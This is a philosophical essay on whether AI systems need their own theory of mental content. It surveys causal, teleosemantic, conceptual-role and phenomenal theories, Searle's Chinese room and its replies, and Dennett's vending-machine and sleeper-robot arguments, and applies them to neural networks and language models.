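# Whether AI Systems Need Their Own Theory of Content

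## What a theory of content explains, and why it was written for people

A theory of content explains what makes a word, a thought or a system's internal state mean what it does. Philosophers developed most of the current theories in the second half of the twentieth century, with people in mind. Computers now produce sentences, credit scores and medical classifications that their users take to mean something. Either the existing theories already cover machines, or they need changes, or machines need a theory of their own.

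A theory of content has to explain how sentences can be about things and be true or false, which is so familiar that it is easy to miss. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate it by comparing the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with the left sock that Alan Turing wore when he began his paper on computability. The sock is not about anything, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is true. The sentence is about a tower and a city, and it is true if the tower stands in the city. The theory has to explain how the word "Paris", typed in Oslo, connects with a place 1,555 km away, and how "Emperor Kanmu" connects with a man who lived more than a thousand years ago.

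Content is what a word, thought or internal state is about or means, and it is what allows them to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers call the property of being about something aboutness, or intentionality. The word "intentionality" has a medieval root, and Franz Brentano brought it back into philosophy in 1874. It has no special tie to doing things on purpose. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that a belief about the weather is as good an example of it as an intention to finish an article. A word or thought can also have content when its object doesn't exist. Children who believe in Santa Claus believe something definite, and it differs from what believers in Poseidon believe.

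### What a thing means, what makes it so, and whose meaning it is

In an example from Cappelen and Dever, a bank's computer gives a loan applicant named Lucie the number 550. If she asks what the number means, the bank can easily answer that it is a poor credit score, but it has much more trouble explaining what makes the number mean that.

Her first question belongs to semantics and her follow-up to metasemantics, the study of what makes things mean what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) quotes the philosopher David Kaplan, who explained the difference with Pig Latin. It is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow, but it has that meaning because of some historical or sociological fact about the people who play the game. Similarly, an anthropologist can record which table manners count as rude in a village, or she can ask how the village came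 to have those rules. Theories of content are metasemantic theories, extended from words to thoughts and other internal states.

Another question is whether a thing's meaning is its own. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of a line of ink about Napoleon's exile to Elba. On the familiar view, the ink is about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use such marks to communicate. It has derived intentionality, which is content a thing has only because people use, interpret or design it that way. Stop signs and the "%" sign have it too. Original intentionality is content a thing has without getting it from its users, interpreters or designers. Thoughts are the standard candidate, since a person can apparently think about percentages before any society agrees on a sign for them.

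Many authors write "intrinsic" where others write "original", which causes confusion because "intrinsic" is also used in the dispute between internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that what goes on inside a speaker or system settles its content, while externalists hold that content also depends partly on outside facts, such as history, surroundings and other speakers. If two people's brains have the same organisation, but one lives among lakes of water and the other among lakes of some other clear liquid, an externalist will say that they have beliefs about different liquids. Nobody has interpreted either of them, though, so each belief is still the believer's own. Dennett and Haugeland count Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke, two of the best-known externalists, among the believers in original intentionality. In the debate over original intentionality, "intrinsic" means "not derived from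 an interpreter", and content can be intrinsic in that sense while depending heavily on the surroundings.

Some externalists hold that the social environment helps to settle what a person thinks, so that one person's thought depends partly on what other people mean. Such a thought is not wholly original under Speaks's strict definition of original intentionality, which is intentionality that no one can explain in terms of other intentional phenomena. It is original under the looser definition, because those other people neither designed the thinker nor use her as a sign. The looser definition is better for comparing people with machines, because the strict one already counts a good deal of human thought as borrowed.

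### The main theories

A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as well, so resemblance can't be what makes it a photograph of Judy. What makes it one is that Judy stood in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe made this sort of point in 1977, and causal theories of content grew from it. Their basic idea is that an internal state means dogs because dogs cause it. Fred Dretske recast the idea in terms of information. A state carries information about whatever it reliably goes with, as the rings in a stump carry information about the age of the tree. Kripke's account of names is related to these theories. Someone names a thing, other speakers pick up the name, and the chain of communication back to the naming fixes what the name refers to.

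Causal theories of content have trouble explaining error. Suppose a state in someone's head occurs whenever she sees a dog, and one evening, in poor light, a fox sets it off. We would naturally say that the state means "dog" and that she has made a mistake. But foxes in poor light also cause the state, so if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox", and she was right. Any error can be explained away like this, by widening the content to cover the case. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. A theory that cannot solve it cannot allow for misrepresentation, which never occurs when smoke indicates fire but is common in thought.

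One repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Fodor replied that the state might then mean "dog in good light", and that the repair does not explain why it still means dog after dark. He proposed instead that the state means dog because its link to foxes depends on its link to dogs, and not the other way round. If dogs didn't trigger the state, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still trigger it even if foxes didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, there is no general agreement on how to separate the right causes from the wrong ones, and the attempts often risk assuming the meaning they are supposed to explain.

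Machine-learning researchers meet the same difficulty, though they can often ignore it. They use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can use, which is enough for engineering. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object when researchers also claim that large models represent the structure of reality because different models arrange their encodings in similar ways. Such measurements show that a state correlates with some feature of the world, but not which of its many correlates is its content or which of its occurrences are mistakes.

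Teleosemantics handles error better. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske in his later work developed this family of theories, in which a state's content depends on the function that evolution or learning selected it to serve. If a mechanism has the function of indicating dogs, it malfunctions when a fox sets it off, however often that happens. The drawback is that content then depends on history, and philosophers disagree about whether something that works the right way but lacks the right history could have states with content.

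Other philosophers explain a state's content by its role among other states. On conceptual role theories, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended, a state means dog partly because it leads whoever has it to conclude "animal". Some versions count only connections inside the head, and others also count connections to the world. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) applies the idea to text. Someone who grasps that buying a car implies buying a vehicle has what Søgaard calls inferential semantics. Robert Cummins's related theory ties content to a match in structure between a whole system of states and some part of the world, much as a map matches a town.

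Interpretationists start from how an observer would interpret a speaker or system. Donald Davidson noticed that one cannot work out what a speaker believes from her words without knowing what they mean, or what they mean without knowing what she believes. He proposed to settle both together, taking her beliefs and meanings to be those that make her right about the world as far as possible. Davidson accepted the odd consequence that nobody who speaks a meaningful language can be radically mistaken. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

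Paul Grice explained the meaning of words by the intentions of speakers. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends her audience to come to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because of that recognition. If she says "You're standing on my foot", she also intends her hearer to believe that she has spoken. She doesn't mean that she has spoken, since the hearer would believe it whatever she intended. Well-known counterexamples include reminding people of what they already believe and using words in thought with no audience. The theory also takes the content of intentions for granted, so it doesn't explain how mental states get their content.

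The last family grounds content in conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* traces its growth to the fact that causal and teleosemantic theories kept failing to determine exact contents. Its supporters, including Uriah Kriegel, Galen Strawson and John Searle, argue that only the felt character of a thought can make it about dogs rather than dogs-or-foxes. If they are right, a machine that feels nothing has no content of its own, regardless of what it was built from or how well it performs.

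### Why people were the model

Philosophers developed all these theories mainly by studying people or, in Cappelen and Dever's words, "by observing a specific animal, with specific biological features and evolutionary history". For example, a teleosemanticist may say that a man's visual experience represents a snake, rather than a thin striped shape, because his ancestors lived among dangerous snakes and did better for recognising them. A program has no such ancestors. Grice's theory requires speakers who recognise one another's intentions, and Davidson's requires a subject who holds sentences true.

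Starting with people was reasonable, because they are the case in which content is least in doubt. Philosophers who study animal signals have since applied tools from theories of mental content, with small changes, to the mating calls of toads and the alarm cries of vervet monkeys, without treating the signals' content as derived from states of the animals' brains. This gives some reason to hope that the theories can be extended further. But toads and monkeys have evolutionary histories, as people do, so a theory that relies on such a history may apply to them and still not apply to a computer.

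Most of the machines in question are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An algorithm sets the weights using examples that engineers supply. A formula measures how far each output falls short (the "loss"), and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this over millions or billions of examples. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that for a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, a word or part of one. After "To be or not to", the model should give "be" a high probability. This stage, pretraining, can use trillions of words, and it yields a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably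 follow instructions. In posttraining, engineers adjust the weights further on sample conversations and people's rankings of different answers to produce a chatbot.

Training a language model to predict words does not by itself rule out that its states are about something other than words. The task that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does after training, and posttraining shapes it for other tasks anyway. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only predicts words, so its states can't be about anything else. Rejecting this inference does not establish that the states have content.

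### Two reasons for thinking that machines need no theory of their own

Philosophers who saw no need for a special theory of machine content had two quite different grounds, which are worth naming separately.

The generality assumption is that a theory of content that is correct for people is also correct for everything else. Causal theorists make this assumption almost explicitly, since they want to explain how a purely physical system can have content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that anyone who builds a genuinely thinking robot must give some of its parts underived content by purely physical means. Cappelen and Dever argue briefly that people "are the original neural network systems", so a theory that works for people must be compatible with neural networks.

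Compatibility is a weak result, and Cappelen and Dever go further. A theory stated in physical terms can be applied to any physical system, but it may give the wrong result, because its conditions may reflect something true of people that has nothing to do with content. A theory that requires biological evolution, for example, implies that no computer ever built has content. The theory alone cannot establish whether that is a discovery about computers or an accident of having studied only animals.

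The borrowing assumption is that machines have only derived content, so a theory for people plus an account of borrowing is enough. Dennett and Haugeland describe its appeal, though they do not share it. On this view, a computer that holds an encyclopedia and answers typed questions is still a tool, even if a naive user might think there was someone in there, and its answers are about the world only through our practices in using it. Even a chess program that conceals its plans and tries to win still seems to be our toy. They call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". It remains popular, and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) draws the same line for language models. It contrasts a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks so, whose thought has meaning for the thinker, with systems whose aboutness comes from human interpretation. Searle's Chinese room is the best-known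 attempt to supply the missing argument.

Under the borrowing assumption, the need for a special theory depends on whether any machine content is the machine's own. If none is, a special theory has nothing to explain, and we only need an account of which users, uses and purposes machine states get their meanings from. If even one state of one network has content that it didn't get from anyone, that account is incomplete.

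One candidate comes from Landau and Keren, who mention that the early layers of image classifiers trained on raw pixels may come to work as edge detectors. No engineer put an edge detector there, and the people who use the classifier never look at it. A defender of borrowing can reply that the layer doesn't represent edges at all, or that the researcher who eventually labels it lends it the content. Neither reply is absurd, but both have drawbacks. The first gives up a natural explanation of why the classifier succeeds. The second implies that the content began on the day of the labelling, even though the layer worked the same way before. Even if both replies fail, machines may not need a special theory, since an existing theory written for people might cover the edge detector unchanged. The borrowing assumption also requires that people have content of their own to lend, which Dennett denies.

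### Four possible answers

Four answers are in play.

- The human theory applies unchanged. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen come close to this for names. On Søgaard's reading, they hold that a language model's words refer because the model takes part in communicative chains, which is how Kripke explained reference for people.
- The human theory applies after philosophers make it more abstract. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove from existing externalist theories the parts that hold only of humans, while keeping enough for the theory still to explain something.
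- Machines need a separate theory. The abstract of the talk *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* raises the possibility that AI systems require "a fundamentally different kind of metasemantics", and Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that the metasemantics of AI will be alien to some extent.
- Machines have no content beyond what their users supply. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further still for language models. It contains the argument that they cannot have even the implicit intentions that fix what a speaker refers to, and that their outputs therefore cannot inherit a meaning from the history of the words either.

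The philosopher Matti Eklund separates the question of whether AI systems genuinely use language from the question of how their semantics and metasemantics would compare with ours if they do. Søgaard's survey shows how easily the second question is overlooked. It lists five standard positions on whether language models have semantics, and adds a sixth that combines the internal and external sources of reference. The positions differ over whether the models have meaning and where it comes from, but the notions they use (inference, structural match, communicative chains) all come from theories of human content.

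The first and last answers can also rest on the same theory. Someone who applies Grice's account to a chatbot unchanged, and who thinks chatbots have no intentions, will conclude that the chatbot means nothing. Someone who applies Kripke's account of names just as faithfully may conclude that the chatbot refers to Napoleon. Their disagreement about the chatbot comes from an earlier disagreement about people.

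## Searle's Chinese room and the claim that computers only borrow meaning

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one such story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but readers can infer that he didn't, and so could a program of this kind. It drew on a "script", a stored description of what people know about restaurants.

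Some AI researchers thought that such programs literally understood the stories and also explained how people understand them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The room and the argument

Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow all the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols, which is what "formal" means in this argument. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions.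 They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back "answers".

The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and he answers the questions equally well. But he understands the English and none of the Chinese, even though he has done everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese.

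Searle later put the point in terms of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1984 version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form alone neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs alone neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The argument's conclusion is narrower than people often assume, because it concerns only what a program provides by itself. A computer running the program is also a physical object with a history and causal links to other things, and the argument does not rule out that it gets content from these. To conclude that computers only borrow content, Searle needs a further premise about where content comes from.

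Searle holds that brain processes cause intentionality, and that anything else that produced it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have thoughts, and that people might one day build an artificial brain that does. But he thinks stones and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, whatever program they run. The intentionality that computers appear to have is, he writes, "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He argues that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and that we speak just as figuratively when we say a computer "understands".

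### Could the whole system understand?

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man in the room does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and walk around outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that the reply would imply that stomachs understand things too, because one can also describe a stomach as taking in information, processing it and giving out results.

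Searle's critics doubt that the man who memorises the rules becomes the system. David Cole and Ned Block compare the case to two people in one head. Cole imagines longer conversations in which someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle's memories and opinions would play no part in producing the answers, so if anyone understood the questions, it would be someone else, and we couldn't infer anything about that person from Searle's ignorance of Chinese. Jack Copeland similarly argues that parts of a person's brain solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, although the person can't.

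These critics are right that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to understand it. But the only evidence they give that the system does understand is its good answers, and Searle's point was that good answers might not be enough. Dennett says Searle has confused having content with being conscious of having it. This objection works only if a system can have content without being conscious of having it, which some philosophers deny.

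### Cameras and legs

According to the robot reply, Searle is right that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but the computer could learn about hamburgers as a child does if it had a body with a television camera, arms and legs.

Searle pointed out that this reply gives up strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the outside world as well as on the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he knows neither fact and has only more symbols to work with.

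Jerry Fodor accepted in 1980 that running a program is not enough for meaning, but he thought Searle was wrong about the robot. A link between symbols and the world may be the wrong kind if it passes through a little man in the robot's head, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. An externalist can go further and say that the man's ignorance of the camera is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room". The sentence is about that robot because the robot's location caused it, even if a listener thinks it is about another robot.

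After this exchange, Searle and Fodor agree that a program alone does not produce content. Searle thinks it also takes the causal powers of a brain, while Fodor thinks the program needs the right connection with the world. The thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it tests only what the man can tell from inside the room.

### Computation in the eye of the beholder

The Chinese room argument assumes that a computer manipulates symbols. Searle later rejected even that assumption, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, and in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that the voltages inside a computer count as 0s and 1s only because someone treats them that way. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it functions as a chair only if someone uses or regards it as one. In the same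 way, on his view, nothing computes except relative to an observer. If so, a computer's users supply its symbols as well as their meanings.

The philosopher John Preston separates two of Searle's arguments. The first is that computation is everywhere. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. The second, which Searle thought more fundamental, is that syntax depends on an observer. A stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but in his view it would not make syntax a physical feature of anything.

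The wall example is Searle's weaker argument. David Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland reply that a computer running WordStar would have gone through different states if someone had pressed different keys, and that nothing similar is true of the wall. Georges Rey answers Searle's deeper argument, that computation depends on an observer because physics doesn't define "being a logical 1". Rey replies that a property can be independent of observers even if physics doesn't define it. Searle himself treats pumping blood as an intrinsic fact about hearts, even though physics has no special term for it.

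The later argument is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If observers impose the formal description of a computer, then the machine in itself is an electrical device full of causes and effects, not a formal thing. A causal theory of content can be applied to it directly, with no step from syntax to meaning. Searle can reply that an electrical device without the powers of a brain has no content, but that reply depends on his claim about brains, and the point about observers adds little to it.

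### From written rules to trained networks

People at Yale wrote Schank's program by hand. Searle said that his argument did not depend on the program's details and that it covered any computer simulation of the mind. He was right in one respect, because a trained network on an ordinary computer does arithmetic, and a person with the weights on paper and enough time could do the same arithmetic without knowing what any of it was about.

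Some philosophers who agreed with Searle about Schank's program still made an exception for networks. Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that the room used the wrong kind of computation, because brains transform patterns of activity instead of applying rules to sentence-like strings. Andy Clark argued that what matters about brains is a flexible fine structure that rule-based programs lack. Searle had already answered this kind of argument by imagining a program that copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In this version, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Anyone convinced by the original room will therefore not accept that a brain-like structure is enough for understanding.

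The origin of the weights makes a bigger difference. Schank's group put their own knowledge of restaurants into the scripts, so it is natural to say that the scripts were about restaurants because the people who wrote them were thinking about restaurants. An image classifier gets its weights from repeated correction on photographs of real dogs and cats, rather than from a programmer. The man doing the sums can't see this history, just as the man in the robot couldn't see the camera. If content depends on such links, his ignorance of them doesn't show that the system lacks content. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later theory would apparently allow content in an artificial system that acquired the right history by learning.

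Language models are a harder case because they learn mostly from text. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* invokes the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how symbols can get a meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter if each is defined only by other symbols. The paper extends the worry to models that also take in images or sound, because text still tends to dominate what they produce. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the problem without solving it. In their framework, a person can arrive at a true or false claim about the world either by consulting and interpreting grounded content or by prompting a trained model, and the second route works without the model having grounded anything.

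Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, so fluency can't be what gives a model's words meaning. This is correct, but an externalist can accept it. That model and one trained on ordinary text would differ in what their training text was connected to, much as two people with similar brains can have beliefs about different liquids. It remains open whether a connection that runs through other people's words gives a model content of its own. Answering that question requires applying theories of content to the models and looking at more than what the man in the room knows. Goldstein and Levinstein do this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, using informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories.

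### If content requires experience

The man's ignorance matters a great deal on phenomenal intentionality theories, which ground content in conscious experience. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) observe in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that for decades philosophers widely assumed that aboutness and conscious experience were independent features of the mind. Phenomenal intentionality theories reject this assumption.

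In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel contrasts the idea with causal and teleosemantic theories. On those theories, intentionality enters the world when some inner state begins to track something outside it, and words, paintings and traffic signs then derive their intentionality from such states. Kriegel keeps this two-stage picture but holds that intentionality enters the world with a certain kind of experience. On his account, everything else that has intentionality derives it from that experience, so without experience there would be no intentionality.

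Charles Siewert argues for the view by pointing out that if someone has an experience as of a square and nothing around her is square, her experience is inaccurate without anyone having to interpret it. Another argument concerns a brain kept alive in a vat and fed the same inputs as a normal brain. Its experience would match a normal person's, and defenders find it obvious that its thoughts would too. Externalists don't find this obvious, and Hilary Putnam argued that the word "vat", used by such a brain, would not refer to vats.

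Defenders also disagree about how much content experience accounts for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes a strong version from a moderate one. On the strong version, experience constitutes every state that has content. On the moderate version, it constitutes some of these states, and the rest depend at least partly on those. Angela Mendelovici has defended the strong version, while Kriegel, David Bourget and Searle himself have defended the moderate one. The difficult cases are beliefs a person holds without thinking about them, such as the belief that grass is green. Searle treats these as dispositions to have conscious thoughts, whereas Mendelovici denies that they have content.

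The strong version implies that a network without experience has no states with content. Searle's version gives the same result, because such a network has no conscious thoughts for its states to be disposed towards. Kriegel's version, however, ties the content of unconscious states to how an ideal rational interpreter would read them, and this interpreter need only be possible. If that applies to networks too, an edge detector that no researcher has ever examined could have content, though it would be borrowed from a merely possible interpreter.

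All these philosophers apply one theory to people and machines, so machines need no theory of their own. They conclude that machines fail the theory's condition, but this assumes that the network has no experience, which a theory of content can't establish. Their view is also compatible with a causal or functional account of consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If experience were a matter of functional organisation, a network might have it.

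This helps explain why Searle keeps asking what the man in the room is aware of. If content requires experience, the man's awareness is a sensible test for understanding. Terry Horgan concluded in 2013 that the real moral of the Chinese room is the need for conscious states. But a critic who thinks a state can have content without anyone being aware of it has no reason to accept the test, so the room can't be used to persuade that critic that experience is necessary.

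Krzanowski argues that even consciousness would not be enough for meaning. He imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and knows what he is trying to do, yet the signs mean nothing to him. A conscious chatbot might likewise produce sentences that meant nothing to it. Kriegel could agree about the hieroglyphs and still say that the copier's experience of their shapes has content. The example counts against assuming that a conscious machine means what it writes, but it does not refute Kriegel's theory.

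### Meaning that a model does not own

More recent versions of the borrowing claim rely less on biology. In *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, Tortoreto (2026) accepts that a language model does more than ink on a page, since it produces new sentences that fit their context. But Tortoreto argues that its intentionality is still derived, because the model is not answerable for what it says. A person who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others can ask for her reasons and hold her to it. A model cannot take on commitments in this way, so it uses meaning that it does not own, which Tortoreto calls semantic parasitism. Training on human feedback adjusts the model to norms that belong to other people.

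Tortoreto compares models with people's implicit beliefs, which are also spread across many connections, learned statistically and hard to inspect. Since people and models share this kind of vehicle, he thinks the difference between them is answerability. Unlike Searle, he doesn't think this difference depends on what a system is made of, and he allows that a machine with a different architecture could in principle become answerable.

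Answerability is a plausible condition on making an assertion, but a less plausible one on having content. Searle ascribed intentionality to dogs and monkeys, which no one expects to give reasons. Tortoreto also ties original intentionality to ownership, which is not part of the usual definition. A state could meet the usual definition even in a system that isn't answerable for anything. Tortoreto's argument therefore applies to a chatbot's claims, but much less to an edge detector inside a classifier.

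*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting intrinsic with derived aboutness. It argues that a thermometer wrongly showing 22°C is faulty rather than mistaken, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Similarly, a chatbot may write that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. The chatbot example is good evidence that the chatbot lacks a settled commitment. The thermometer example is less useful, because a teleosemanticist will not sharply distinguish being faulty from being mistaken.

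### What is special about brains

In all his answers, Searle returns to the claim that brains have the power to produce content. Critics object that he assumes this when he needs to show it. Ray Kurzweil argues that by Searle's reasoning brains don't understand anything either, because they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves. Leibniz had described a similar case in the *Monadology*, in which someone who walked through a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. The same would be true of someone who walked through an enlarged brain.

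The Churchlands add a case in which this kind of inspection misleads. A man in a dark room waves a magnet, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He is wrong, and his failure to see light is no evidence for his conclusion.

Searle has a fair answer to Kurzweil. We understand things, so we know without studying neurons that brains produce understanding. We have no such independent knowledge about computers. So the comparison with brains doesn't show that any computer has content, though it does show that finding no meaning among a computer's parts is a poor reason to deny that it has content.

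Searle's answer doesn't identify which features of the brain produce understanding. He says a thinking machine would need powers equal to the brain's, which he calls a trivial consequence of his view, but he leaves it to science to discover what those powers are. An artificial network might have some of them if they lie in the pattern of connections between neurons, as Steven Pinker suggests, but it has none if they lie in the biochemistry. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a surgeon who replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The patient would go on talking exactly as before but, if Searle is right, would at some stage stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this, but he cannot say when it would happen without knowing which powers the chips lack. He also assumes that people have original content, and Dennett rejects that too.

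## Dennett's vending machine and the claim that human meaning is borrowed too

Dennett argued against original content in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He claimed that human thoughts get their content the same way a vending machine's states do.

### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett's example is an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts US quarters and rejects other objects. He calls the device a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a physical state he labels Q, which we would naturally read as "US quarter here now". But certain metal slugs also put it into Q, and by the laws of physics they do so just as reliably as quarters.

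This is a simple case of the disjunction problem. Nothing in the mechanism makes Q mean "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug". According to Dennett, accepting a slug is an error only because the machine's designers, builders, owners and users share the intention that it detect quarters. Nobody has to be thinking of that intention at the time. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar point about a bank's messages, in which "Samuel" can refer to different customers on different occasions without any employee having that customer in mind.

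Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell US quarters from quarter-balboas dated 1966 to 1984. Once the device is at work in a Panamanian drinks machine, its accepting state means "quarter-balboa here now", even though nothing inside the device has changed. Accepting a US quarter is now an error, just as accepting a quarter-balboa was in the United States.

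The first coin after the move is harder to classify, and Dennett's answer depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is already its function, and it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing. Later acceptances will mean "quarter-balboa" once someone notices that the device is useful and starts using it to detect quarter-balboas.

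Dennett expected his opponents to agree with all this. When he first brought up the example, Fodor told him it was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. On this view, there is no deeper fact about what Q means, and we can describe the device in whatever way is convenient.

Dennett says the same about people. He imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only trained biologists with special apparatus could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett disagrees, and he treats the belief in such facts as part of the belief in original intentionality. The usual definition requires only that a thought not get its content from an interpreter,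 and Jones's thought could meet that requirement while being indeterminate between horses and schmorses.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

In Dennett's second case, someone plans to hibernate until 2401 so that she can see the 25th century. She can't rely on her descendants to look after her capsule, so she builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot must find energy and keep out of danger. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also have to compete with similar robots or form alliances with them. Its owner is unconscious, so it has to make its own plans. It may start century-long projects that she would have thought foolish, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

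Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived content must say that the robot's plans are about things only because its job is to protect her. Dennett replies that people are in the same position. Richard Dawkins described living bodies as "survival machines" that exist because they helped their genes persist, although people can ignore that goal and choose others. If the robot's origin makes its content derived, ours is derived too. Dennett writes that a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about anything than one on paper.

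Genes can't design anything, so Dennett gives the designer's role to natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. So animals have hearts for a reason, even though nothing represented that reason at the time. Dennett says that if any intentionality is original, meaning it comes from no further source, it is natural selection's.

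The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that her own thoughts have original content, and who accepts that evolution produced her, can conclude that a product of design may have original content, and so the robot may too. Either way, the fact that people built a machine for their own purposes doesn't by itself show that its content is borrowed. Anyone defending the borrowing assumption has to find a relevant difference between engineering and natural selection.

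### The intentional stance

Dennett's theory of content begins with prediction. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a defence of language models against their critics, illustrates it with everyday examples. To predict what a piece of wood will do, we need only know its physical properties, such as its size and weight. With a chainsaw, it helps to know what the parts are for, since we then expect the chain to move when someone pulls the starter cord. With people and animals, we usually have to work out what they believe and want, and assume that they will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. Dennett calls these strategies the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance.

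*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". An interpreter works out what such a thing believes by asking what it ought to believe in its circumstances and assuming that its beliefs are mostly true and consistent. The test is the same for a person, a frog and a computer, so if Dennett is right, machines need no theory of content of their own. *AI Wellbeing* applies the test to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. One such agent organises a party, and its many conversations during the day have little in common unless we credit it with that goal.

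*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also treats brains and machines alike. It identifies intentionality with a finite structure that produces correct and independent outputs over some range of questions, and it holds that trained language models have such a structure. It therefore rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both. The two-bitser is an awkward case for this definition because an American and a Panamanian would disagree about which of its outputs were correct, and something other than the structure has to settle whose judgment counts.

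A common complaint about the intentional stance is that it lets us attribute beliefs to almost anything. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepts this, and treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. He excludes objects such as lecterns, because saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. That limit is reasonable, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a thermostat has no beliefs.

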